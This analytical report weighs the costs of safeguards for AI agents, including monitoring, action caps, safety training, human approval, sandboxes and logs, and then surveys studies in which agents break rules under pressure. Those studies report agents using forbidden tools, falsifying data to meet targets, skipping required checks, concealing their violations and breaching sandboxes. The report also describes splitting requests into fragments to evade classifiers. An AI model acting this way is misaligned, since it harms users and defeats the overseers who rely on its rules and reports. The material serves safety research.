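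Some safeguards still add more overhead than this. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a set of security components added 28.4% to the running time of LLaMA-2-13B, a small model from 2023. Almost half of that came from a filter that looks for unnatural text. The components took 88 milliseconds and the model only 310, so the percentage is high partly because the model was fast. Other defences use more time and energy because they make the model write more. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared several on three small models and found that both rose with the amount of output. SmoothLLM, which has the model answer several altered copies of each prompt, had the highest overhead.

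OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's 1% are overheads for different kinds of monitoring. Anthropic's classifiers check a conversation for a narrow range of content, while OpenAI's investigators have to work out whether a long series of actions, each of which may be innocent, amounts to a break-in. OpenAI's system is also new, and the first published version of Anthropic's classifiers had an overhead of over 20%. The overhead of monitoring agents may fall in the same way, but OpenAI's single estimate can't show a trend.

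Monitoring at $0.20 per complaint was worthwhile only if the shop bore more than 22% of the harm. At $0.01 per complaint, equally effective monitoring would be worthwhile if the shop bore just a little over 1%.

A developer can also pay to make the agent itself easier to monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer written reasoning generally gives a monitor more information. A developer could therefore replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model would be just as capable and easier to monitor, but would use more computing power overall.

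### Isolation and caps

Unlike monitoring, a resource limit restricts what an agent can do. OpenAI imposed such limits on its own research after the Hugging Face break-in. It required stronger sandboxes for programs that run model-written code, cut riskier work off from the internet, and reduced the permissions that were always on. OpenAI says this took substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no figure, and a significant number of workloads had not yet moved to the new environments when it published the account.

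Much of this cost is a one-off, unlike the 20% for monitoring. If isolation costs $1 million to set up, that is $0.10 per task for a company that runs ten million tasks and $10 per task for one that runs 100,000. This favors the large company, although the delay hurts it more if it is in a race. OpenAI also had to rebuild systems that were already in use, but the shop has one agent to connect to two systems and can set narrow permissions before switching it on.

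A cap on steps, time or spending needs almost no computing power, because the software only has to count. The drawback is that the cap cuts off some jobs too early. But it also saves money on jobs that would never finish, such as the $47,000 exchange between two agents that Ye and Tan describe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each action costs $0.05 and the shop receives 1,000 complaints. The agent settles 970 of them within 50 actions, using 20 on average. Another 20 take between 50 and 100 actions, with an average of 80. The agent gets stuck on the last 10 and repeats itself for 2,000 actions on each before somebody notices. An employee settles any complaints the agent leaves unfinished, at $15 each.

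| Cap per complaint | Agent's cost | Employees' cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,050 | $150 | $2,200 |
| 100 actions | $1,100 | $150 | $1,250 |
| 50 actions | $1,045 | $450 | $1,495 |

A cap of 100 actions reduces the total cost by 43% and stops no case that the agent could have settled, so its safety tax is negative. Tightening the cap to 50 saves another $55 in fees but sends 20 more complaints to employees, which costs $300. The tighter cap is still better than none, but only because the agent gets stuck on ten cases, and without those it would lose the shop money.

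The example assumes the agent works the same way with or without a cap. If longer reasoning is easier to monitor, a tight cap on how much the agent may write could save on fees but also make its misbehavior harder to spot.

### Lost ability

Safety training can also make a model less capable. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this in reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer. Their term "safety tax" covers only lost reasoning accuracy, not money or delay.

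They took openly available reasoning models and trained them further on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals as the answers. One version of this data, DirectRefusal, had a short, fixed piece of reasoning before each refusal. The other, SafeChain, had long reasoning. They then tested the models on mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and on 1,000 new harmful questions. Their main results are for a model called s1.1-32B:

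| Stage of training | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model almost harmless, but lowered its accuracy by more than the reasoning training had raised it. On one mathematics competition, the model solved 4 of 30 problems instead of 12. The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight processors, so nearly all of the downside was lost ability.

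The drop in scores varied a lot between models. SafeChain lowered a second model's score on the science questions by only 1 point, but harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model's score fell by 8 points and the model became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%.

These results come from a crude method. Huang and colleagues did the safety training last and included no ordinary reasoning problems that might have preserved the model's reasoning ability. DirectRefusal may have taught the model to stop reasoning early on any question. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose method they simplified, said its own final training stage improved harmlessness and refined reasoning at the same time.

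Researchers have since looked for ways to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, such as freezing the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning or using shorter reasoning in the safety data. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that earlier methods had helped but a slight loss remained. The problem was still open in November 2026, when *SAVeR²* proposed another method, which trains on examples of moderate difficulty and rewards safe behavior that can be verified.

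A finished product can be both safe and good at reasoning. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison by researchers at Huawei, found that the three safest of 32 models were all reasoning models. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that safety training left their reasoning intact, because nobody knows how well they would have reasoned without it.

For the shop, this tax applies only to constraints inside the model. A refund limit or an external monitor can stop a task, but it doesn't change the model, so it can't make the agent worse at reading a complaint.

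### Paying only for dangerous actions

A company doesn't have to protect every action equally. It could save the most expensive treatment for the few actions that might do serious damage, for example by having several models check them, or by giving them to a slower model that has gone through much more testing. If a share f of actions costs M times as much as usual, the total cost rises by

f × (M − 1)

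A safeguard that makes an action cost 100 times as much adds 9.9% to the total bill if it applies to 0.1% of actions, and 99% if it applies to 1%. A company may therefore be able to afford even a very expensive safeguard, but only if it can limit the safeguard to a very small share of actions.

That depends on how well it can pick out the dangerous actions. Suppose that 0.1% of actions are dangerous, and that a detector decides which ones get the 100-fold treatment. Leaving aside the cost of the detector:

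| Dangerous actions caught | False alarms among harmless actions | Rise in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 9.9% |
| 90% | 0.05% | 13.9% |
| 90% | 1% | 108% |
| 99% | 1% | 109% |

Harmless actions are so common that even a 1% false-alarm rate ruins the saving. Anthropic's newer system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, which is low enough to keep most of the saving.

The other kind of error is a dangerous action that gets only the ordinary treatment. At $0.05 each, a million actions cost $50,000, and 1,000 of them are dangerous. If one in a hundred of those would go wrong without the expensive treatment, and the treatment always works, a detector that catches 90% of dangerous actions leaves an average of one accident per million actions. Moving from the second row of the table to the last would cut that to 0.1 accidents for about $47,000, or $53,000 per accident prevented. That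 is too much to pay to prevent a corrupted customer record, but it might be worth paying to prevent the loss of the whole database. Giving every action the expensive treatment would make sense only if an accident cost more than about $49 million.

Detectors can be much less accurate on hard cases than on easy ones. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports that the classifier ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the harmless prompts in the test were ordinary instructions, but only 15% to 31% when they were deliberately difficult. The false alarm rate was 1% in both cases. Another classifier, WildGuard, caught at least 97% throughout, so the choice of detector can decide whether the scheme works.

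The calculation also assumes that misses are random, which they may not be. People who got past Anthropic's older classifiers by splitting their questions into harmless fragments were deliberately looking for cases the classifiers would miss. An attacker in control of an agent could similarly split a theft into small, ordinary-looking steps. To counter this, Cunningham and colleagues had the classifier read the whole exchange, and OpenAI's investigators examine the full sequence of an agent's actions. Reviewing a whole sequence takes more computing power than checking one action at a time.

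Often, though, a company can separate dangerous actions from safe ones without a detector. The shop knows in advance that deleting records and paying large refunds are dangerous, so it can reserve those permissions for a separate, more expensive agent. This works less well for agents that write and run their own programs, because permission to run a program can allow almost any action.

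## What human approval and record-keeping cost

The shop could give dangerous actions to an employee instead of a more expensive agent, but people cost much more than computing. At a wage of $30 an hour, a minute of an employee's attention costs $0.50, more than twice the $0.20 of monitoring in the earlier example. The other accountability measures (logs, agent identities and published safety tests) need far less human time.

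### One complaint, step by step

Suppose a customer writes that a table arrived with a cracked leg. The agent reads the message and looks up the order. Neither step changes anything, so nobody needs to approve them. The agent then corrects the delivery record, orders a new leg, refunds the delivery fee and writes to the customer. An employee might have to approve each of these actions. Someone might also check the finished case and sign for it, accepting responsibility for any mistakes.

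In this invented example, an employee working alone takes 30 minutes to handle a complaint, which costs $15. The agent takes 20 actions and costs $1. The employee needs two minutes to approve a change, because they have to open the case and understand it, and ten minutes to check the result.

| What the employee does | Staff time | Total cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 min | $1.00 | $14.00 |
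| Approves one plan for the whole case | 3 min | $2.50 | $12.50 |
| Approves four changes | 8 min | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| Approves four changes and checks the result | 18 min | $10.00 | $5.00 |
| Approves all 20 actions, at 1.5 minutes each | 30 min | $16.00 | −$1.00 |

The agent is worth using as long as it needs less than 28 minutes of staff time. Approvals also delay the job. If the employee takes 15 minutes to get to each request, four approvals add an hour to a job that the agent might finish in five minutes. The employee can do other work in the meantime, so the delay hurts the shop mostly by making customers impatient, which is the d in the affordability condition.

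Approvals may not be worth their cost, even if the agent still saves money with them. By the earlier figures, the expected loss from an unmonitored agent is $1 per complaint. Preventing all of that loss would justify only two minutes of an employee's wages per complaint, but approving four changes takes eight minutes. If all the expected loss came from the 1% of complaints in which the agent deletes a record, however, it would be $100 for each of those complaints. A check that caught every mistake would then justify up to 200 minutes of wages for each one.

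### Approving without reading

Real employees don't catch every mistake. The best data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which at first asked for permission before it changed a file or ran most commands. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users developed approval fatigue within weeks, paying less attention to each request as they saw more of them. They approved about 93% of requests, or 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

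Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did not know what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. An automatic check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers rejected six commands that the check would have let through, so adding human approval to the check would have raised the catch rate by only about 0.6 percentage points.

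The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Unnecessary requests therefore waste time and make people less likely to block the dangerous commands that come later.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and people guarding their own customer database might check more carefully. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Still, if the shop's employee caught 13.6% of dangerous actions, the approvals would save about $0.14 per complaint, enough to pay for 16 seconds of the employee's time. The approvals would also leave a record that somebody had approved each action, which is misleading if nobody had considered it.

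Frequent approval requests can also lead people to switch off protection. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe how users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, moved to a mode without enforced limits or wrote very broad exceptions. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command that began with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything. In Claude Code, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

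People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Users probably rejected some of those plans because they wanted something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how many were unsafe. Approving one plan is also cheaper than approving four changes, as the table shows.

### Sandboxes and automatic reviewers

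A sandbox makes many permission requests unnecessary, because the agent has to ask only when it needs something outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) describes a sandbox that limits which folders Claude Code can change and which servers it can reach. In internal use, this sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. If the shop's agent made 20 requests per complaint, the same reduction would leave about three.

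Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs wider network access breaks the isolation. This maintenance increases with the number of tools and systems the agent uses, but hardly at all with the number of complaints.

A second model can review the requests that remain. Trębacz and colleagues give an example of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. At two minutes each, 720 human approvals would have taken 24 hours, while three would have taken six minutes.

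These reviewers also make mistakes. OpenAI's caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted. An earlier version of Anthropic's missed 17% of 52 real cases of this kind and blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

Anthropic considers this a big improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but arguably worse for anyone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check.

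In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans and began paying for the extra computing itself instead of charging those users. It reports that users of automatic review on its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program), though the teams that adopted it may have been more productive anyway. Still, automatic review can be both faster and safer than asking a person each time, at least for routine work.

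The value of approval also depends on who gives it. A programmer can usually tell what a command will do, but an office worker often can't. Anthropic therefore put the first version of Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, in a sealed virtual machine instead of relying on the user's judgment. The shop's employee is well qualified to approve a refund but probably not a database command.

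### How much freedom users give agents

Users also change how they supervise an agent as they get to know it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share rose to more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between user messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

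Watching agents also takes attention, and it becomes harder as they write longer programs or work in groups. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that Anthropic's business customers ran, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks. A model classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none, so the true figures are probably lower.

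About 0.8% of the actions in the sample appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that needed approval only for irreversible actions would ask once every 125 actions, or about once every six complaints. The shop's agent would ask more often, because it sends messages to customers and pays refunds, but approval could still be affordable if the shop required it for only a few kinds of action.

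Anthropic argues against laws that would require people to approve every action an AI agent takes, saying they would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. It has a commercial interest in that position, though its later experiment supports it. Users dropped approvals mainly because the requests got in their way, which can happen even in a company without competitors. Competition adds to the pressure by making the lost time matter more.

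### Checking the finished work

Someone may have to check the result even if nobody approves the steps. *Verification Is the Next Bottleneck in AI-Assisted Development* (Ray, 2026) summarizes an argument by the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu that the cost of automating work is falling fast, but people's capacity to check that work isn't growing.

The argument is easiest to see with a long job. Suppose a person would take L hours at an hourly wage of w. The agent's computing costs c for each of those hours, and checking an attempt takes a fraction r of the time that doing the job would take. The agent succeeds with probability p, and after a failure it starts again. The average cost of a successful result is

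(c + r × w) × L / p

which is less than the person's cost, w × L, when

p > r + c / w

With invented values of $100 for w, $10 for c and 20% for r, the agent has to succeed more than 30% of the time to save money. That threshold would fall to 20% if computing were free, or to 10% if checking were free. If the agent succeeds half the time, a 40-hour job costs $2,400, including $1,600 for checking, instead of $4,000.

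A better model that succeeds 95% of the time lowers the total to about $1,260, but checking still accounts for two-thirds of it. That proportion changes only if the company spends less time on each check or the price of computing changes. But if the agent used $40 of computing for each hour of work it replaced, computing would cost twice as much as checking.

Some evidence suggests that human work limits the gains from agents. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. With the most autonomous tools, their coding activity rose by a cumulative 180%. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, this led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

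Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. Besides checking the code, people have to decide what to build and when to release it, and they would have to make those decisions even if safety didn't matter.

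That paper dates from May 2026, and agents have since taken over more of the checking. Osmani reports in *Agentic Code Review* that more than one in five code reviews on GitHub now involve an agent. AAIF describes how the company A Place for Mom accepted 2,822 of 3,478 proposed code changes in ten months with the help of a ten-stage review by several agents. These figures show that companies can automate a lot of review, but they don't measure how many serious errors the automated reviewers miss.

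By late 2026, the argument had become weaker for software, where a company can run a program to see whether it works. It remains stronger in law, medicine and finance, where Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work may take significant effort. The shop is somewhere in between, because software can confirm that a refund matches the order, but an employee may have to decide whether the customer deserved it.

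### Logs and agent identities

Reading logs costs far more than storing them. If each complaint left 100 kilobytes of records, a million complaints would produce 100 gigabytes, which would cost a few dollars a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. If an employee paid $30 an hour spent five minutes on each of 1% of the complaints, the review would cost $25,000. A company can avoid most of that expense by reading logs only after something has gone wrong, which helps explain the harm but comes too late to prevent it.

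OpenAI's logs for Codex include users' instructions, approval decisions and network activity, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI’s Auto-Review Mode Cuts Interruptions For Low-Risk Codex Actions*. These records can help investigators work out why an agent did something. But Anthropic warns that if a hidden instruction tricks an agent into sending out private data, the log may show only a successful, authorized request.

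Isolating an agent can make record-keeping harder. The virtual machine around Claude Cowork also kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. In response, Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but it admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

Giving agents identities takes some engineering at the start and very little work per action. Claude Cowork gives each session its own limited credential, which the company can cancel without affecting the user's other access. Among agents that visit websites, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found one, ChatGPT Agent, that adds a cryptographic signature to every request so the site can confirm its origin. Only 7 of the 30 agents in the index published stable identifying details, and 6 presented themselves as ordinary web browsers.

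Signing a request takes very little computing, so a more likely reason for this is that a website can turn away an agent that identifies itself. Staufer and colleagues cite findings by the internet company Cloudflare that Perplexity, an AI search company, used undeclared crawlers to get around websites' blocks. For an agent that shops or searches on other companies' sites, the main drawback of identifying itself may be lost access, which competitors avoid by hiding their agents. The furniture shop's agent works only in the shop's own systems, so the shop has no such reason to hide it.

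### Published safety tests

Developers can also make themselves accountable by publishing how they tested an agent. Staufer and colleagues looked for this information on 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025. They found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had a system card (a public report on a system's abilities and risks) about the agent itself rather than the model inside it. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* adds that 13 of the agents had "frontier levels" of autonomy, and only four of those disclosed any safety evaluations.

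High cost does not convincingly explain all of this. Testing a version of an agent, like setting up isolation, is a one-off cost, which is small per customer for a popular product. The four system cards came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Microsoft, Salesforce and SAP can also afford to produce them, but their agents had none. Smaller developers may find thorough testing harder to pay for.

Weak demand fits the pattern better. Staufer and colleagues found a recognized security or compliance standard for 25 of the 30 agents. Business software companies apparently pay for outside assurance when their customers expect it, and those customers may not yet expect safety tests of the agent. However, developers published capability results for only nine agents, so they were not very open about performance either.

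Low disclosure might also have little to do with cost or demand. Almost all the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and some developers may think the model's safety report is enough. Others may test privately and fear that publishing a bad result would help rivals or lawyers. The index used public information and developers' comments, but only 4 of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. A missing result therefore doesn't mean nobody ran the test.

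## How agents behave when a limit stands between them and a target

Experiments suggest that a constraint often changes how an agent works, although the cost estimates so far assume it doesn't. When a rule makes a task hard or impossible to finish, many agents break the rule, so a constraint can prevent less harm than its designer expected.

### When following the rule means failing

Suppose the furniture shop's manual requires the agent to check a customer's photos before paying for damage, and the check takes five actions. An agent with plenty of actions left can easily do this, but one that is about to run out must either leave the complaint unsettled or skip the check.

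Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, use the term "agentic pressure" for the conflict an agent faces when a limit stands between it and its target. The pressure can come from a shortage of time, steps or money, from tools that keep failing, or from a user who insists that the task is urgent, even if nobody asks the agent to break a rule.

In one example, a traveler must reach Tokyo by 9:00, but a strict policy forbids flying. The agent searches for trains, finds that the fastest arrives five hours late, tries again, and then books a flight as an exception. When the request doesn't sound urgent, the agent explains that no permitted route exists and stops.

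Jiang and Tang built conflicts like this into three existing agent tests and added a medical scenario. They measured the share of rules each agent followed and how often it succeeded. If a task was impossible, they counted a justified refusal as success.

| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Success, low pressure | Success, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
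| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |

All five models followed fewer rules under high pressure. Jiang and Tang emphasize GPT-4o, which seems to have achieved more by following fewer rules, but only two of the five models succeeded more often.

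They also argue that better reasoning makes the problem worse, because a capable model can write a more persuasive excuse. Rule-following did fall the most in the two strongest models, but even under high pressure they followed more rules than the other three did under low pressure. The evidence about excuses comes from scores that GPT-4o gave to the models' written reasoning, including its own.

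Asking GPT-4o to criticize its plan before acting did not help. Gemini did better when the part of the agent that plans did not see urgent messages or tool failures. It followed 55.8% of the rules under high pressure, up from 46.8%. The same change improved GPT-4o's score by less than two percentage points.

### Can a spending cap cause violations?

Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, turn the idea into a formula. Leaving out a term for how sensitive each model is, it says

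pressure = (work still needed / resources left) × urgency

The agent compares the cost of failing, which grows with pressure, with a fixed penalty for breaking a rule. It does better by breaking the rule when

pressure × (fall in the chance of failure) > penalty

According to Jiang and colleagues, an agent breaks a rule when the pressure is greater than the penalty. This condition is exact only if the agent is certain to fail by following the rule and to succeed by breaking it.

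Suppose a complaint needs 20 more actions, five of them for the photo check, and the penalty is 1. If the agent can take only 16 more actions and there is no special urgency, pressure is 20/16, or 1.25. The agent is certain to fail if it follows the rule, but without the check it needs only 15 actions, so it skips the check. If it can take 40 more actions, it can finish either way and gains nothing by skipping the check, however urgent the customer's message is.

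Jiang and colleagues conclude that pressure must rise toward infinity as any budget runs down, even when every tool works. Their formula doesn't support this, because the remaining work shrinks too. If an agent has 20 actions to do and 40 available, the ratio of remaining work to remaining budget is 0.5. Ten actions later it is 10/30, or 0.33. Pressure rises only if the budget was too small from the start, or if failing tools add to the work. Jiang and colleagues describe their equations as conceptual, and their table of results matches the one in Jiang and Tang, so the paper adds no independent evidence.

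Still, the formula suggests that a tight resource limit can cause violations. In the earlier example of 1,000 complaints, lowering the cap from 100 actions to 50 sent 20 more complaints to employees and cost the shop $245 overall.

But suppose the agent knows about the cap and keeps those 20 complaints under it by skipping the photo check. The shop no longer pays employees $300 to handle them, so the tighter cap now seems to save $55. If undeserved refunds average more than $2.75 per complaint, they cancel the saving, and the shop may not notice. In the affordability condition, the cap's Δp is smaller than the shop believes and could even be negative.

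The danger comes from combining a limit that software enforces with a rule that appears only in the agent's instructions. The agent can't exceed the limit, so it skips the check to save actions. The shop could avoid this by having the payment software refuse any damage refund without a completed check, or by letting the agent hand over a complaint without counting that as a failure.

This is an inference from the theory. The main experiment by Jiang and Tang puts a rule in conflict with an urgent goal and doesn't vary a cap by itself. In a preliminary study, they found that agents also followed fewer constraints when tasks ran past 50 steps or tools became unreliable. A direct test would give the same agents the same rule under several caps.

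### A forbidden tool that works

The largest of these studies, *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), also used shortages to put agents under pressure, but the shortages were described only in messages. It gave 12 models 5,874 simulated tasks in four dangerous areas: cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and AI systems that copy themselves or gain resources. Each agent had a safe tool and a forbidden one. It was told that both would complete the task and warned about the harm the forbidden tool would do.

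The safe tool always returned an error that wasn't the agent's fault. The agent then received up to 12 increasingly insistent messages. Depending on the task, these were about deadlines, money, scarce resources, threats to the agent itself, offers of more power, or weak oversight. If the agent gave up, it was still sent the next message.

With no pressure, the models used the forbidden tool in an average of 18.6% of tasks. By the last message, the average was 46.9%, with individual models ranging from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The increase varied widely between models. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 3.7% to 77.8%, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from 3.6% to 12.2%.

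Some of this rise may come from having more chances to misbehave. An agent had at most 12 turns before the first message but up to 156 by the end, and a single use of the forbidden tool counted as misuse. But more than 90% of the misuse by GPT-4o and Qwen 3 8B came immediately after a message, which suggests that the messages mattered.

Ignorance of the rules explains little of the misuse. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools, the models said no over 99% of the time. Giving the tool a harmless-sounding name raised average misuse to 64.2%, even though the warning stayed the same. For OpenAI's o4-mini, misuse rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Some of the caution in the first set of results was apparently a reaction to alarming tool names.

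All six kinds of pressure increased misuse, including messages about time and resources. This makes it more plausible that a cap could also increase misuse, but the test used messages about shortages rather than a real cap. It also gave agents no safe way to finish the task, so its percentages don't predict how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

### Targets and orders to keep going

Companies that want to grow often set targets for their staff, and they can do the same for agents. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests how agents respond when an honest result would miss the target. In one of its 40 scenarios, an agent has to recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial, but only 30 in the database qualify. The agent can report the shortfall or falsify the data.

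Each scenario had two versions, one that ordered the agent to reach the target and one that only made the target look important. Four AI models judged the results, and none judged its own runs. The latest version of the study covers 12 models, including several from 2026. The rate of serious violations ranged from zero in 80 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for xAI's Grok 4.20. It was 21.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 43.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

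Agents went wrong even without a direct order. Among comparable pairs of runs, one with the order and one without, the agent went wrong in both runs in 109 pairs, only with the order in 50, and only without it in 30. Behavior also varied with the setting. Agents manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing it for a journal article, but in only 4.5% when doing nearly the same task for a grant renewal.

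Newer models were not reliably better. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found that the violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than chance would explain, and both were increases, from 6.3% to 21.2% for GPT and from 40.0% to 62.8% for Grok. In three other families, violations became less severe.

Simply telling an agent to finish the job can have a similar effect. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 openly available models on office tasks that they could not complete without breaking a rule. The user had left and nobody else could give permission, so the only acceptable outcome was to stop and report. In half of the runs, the software instructed the agent to keep going until it finished and sent up to six reminders if it stopped.

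| Where the rule appeared | Violations without the push to finish | Violations with the push |
|---|---|---|
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The agents had seen the rules before they broke them, and in 87 of 98 sampled violations of document rules, they had first written the rule down. Reminders without an instruction to continue made little difference, so that instruction seems to have caused most of the increase in violations. Lee and colleagues connect this to the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved OpenAI models whose training had made them persistent.

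The push to finish also raised the median number of tool calls per run from 22 to 41 and more than tripled the amount of text the models read. A company that tells its agent never to stop therefore pays higher fees and gets more violations, though it also gets more finished tasks.

Moving a rule from a manual into the agent's instructions is a very easy safety measure, and it had a larger effect than the push to finish. Under that push, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, broke 89.7% of the rules when they were in documents and 15.5% when the same rules were in its instructions. The shop could move its photo check in a minute, but a company with hundreds of rules couldn't fit them all into every set of instructions.

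The choice of model matters even more. When agents were pushed to finish, the rate at which they violated document rules ranged from 1.0% to 89.7% across models. Lee and colleagues sampled 19 or 20 runs from each of the six models with the most violations, and no model disclosed its violations in more than 9 of them. A company therefore can't rely on an agent to report its own violations and would need logs that the agent doesn't write itself.

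### Training an agent to win customers

In the experiments so far, the pressure comes from the task. A company can also build that pressure into the model by training the agent on whatever wins business. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, competed to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another model played an audience of 20 people with different personalities. El and Zou then trained the models on the versions the audience preferred.

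According to the paper's summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. However, each pair combines results from different training runs. The table below uses figures from the same run, and only for models that also learned from the audience's comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained one, minus 50%.

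| Task and model | Gain, in points | Type of harmful content | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The last row is the exception. Most increases were small in absolute terms. The Llama sales model, for example, wrote about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Disinformation from Qwen on social media rose much more.

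The results don't prove that deception won customers. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading after training but hardly more successful. Real people chose the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, but that doesn't show whether they liked the false claims or just better writing.

El and Zou still provide some of the best support for O'Neill and colleagues' worry that a company's pursuit of growth can carry over into its AI systems. The models picked up habits that the audience rewarded, or at least failed to punish, but they didn't start to pursue growth for its own sake, as in the paperclip example. Misled customers and voters bear most of the harm, so the company has little reason to look for it unless the company loses money through refunds, lawsuits or lost trust.

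### Can capability and restraint rise together?

Many of the models in these studies are now old. PropensityBench tested models from 2025 and earlier, and agents have become much more capable since then. But PropensityBench (Sehwag and colleagues) found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its misuse of forbidden tools (a correlation of about 0.1), which suggests that the problem won't necessarily get worse as models become more capable.

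Anthropic's recent results are more hopeful. In November 2026, the company tested its recent models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

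Mythos 5.2 is also more capable. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be verified. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models are up to 30% faster than the 5.1 versions and cost less to use. If the added restraint imposed a safety tax, other improvements more than offset it.

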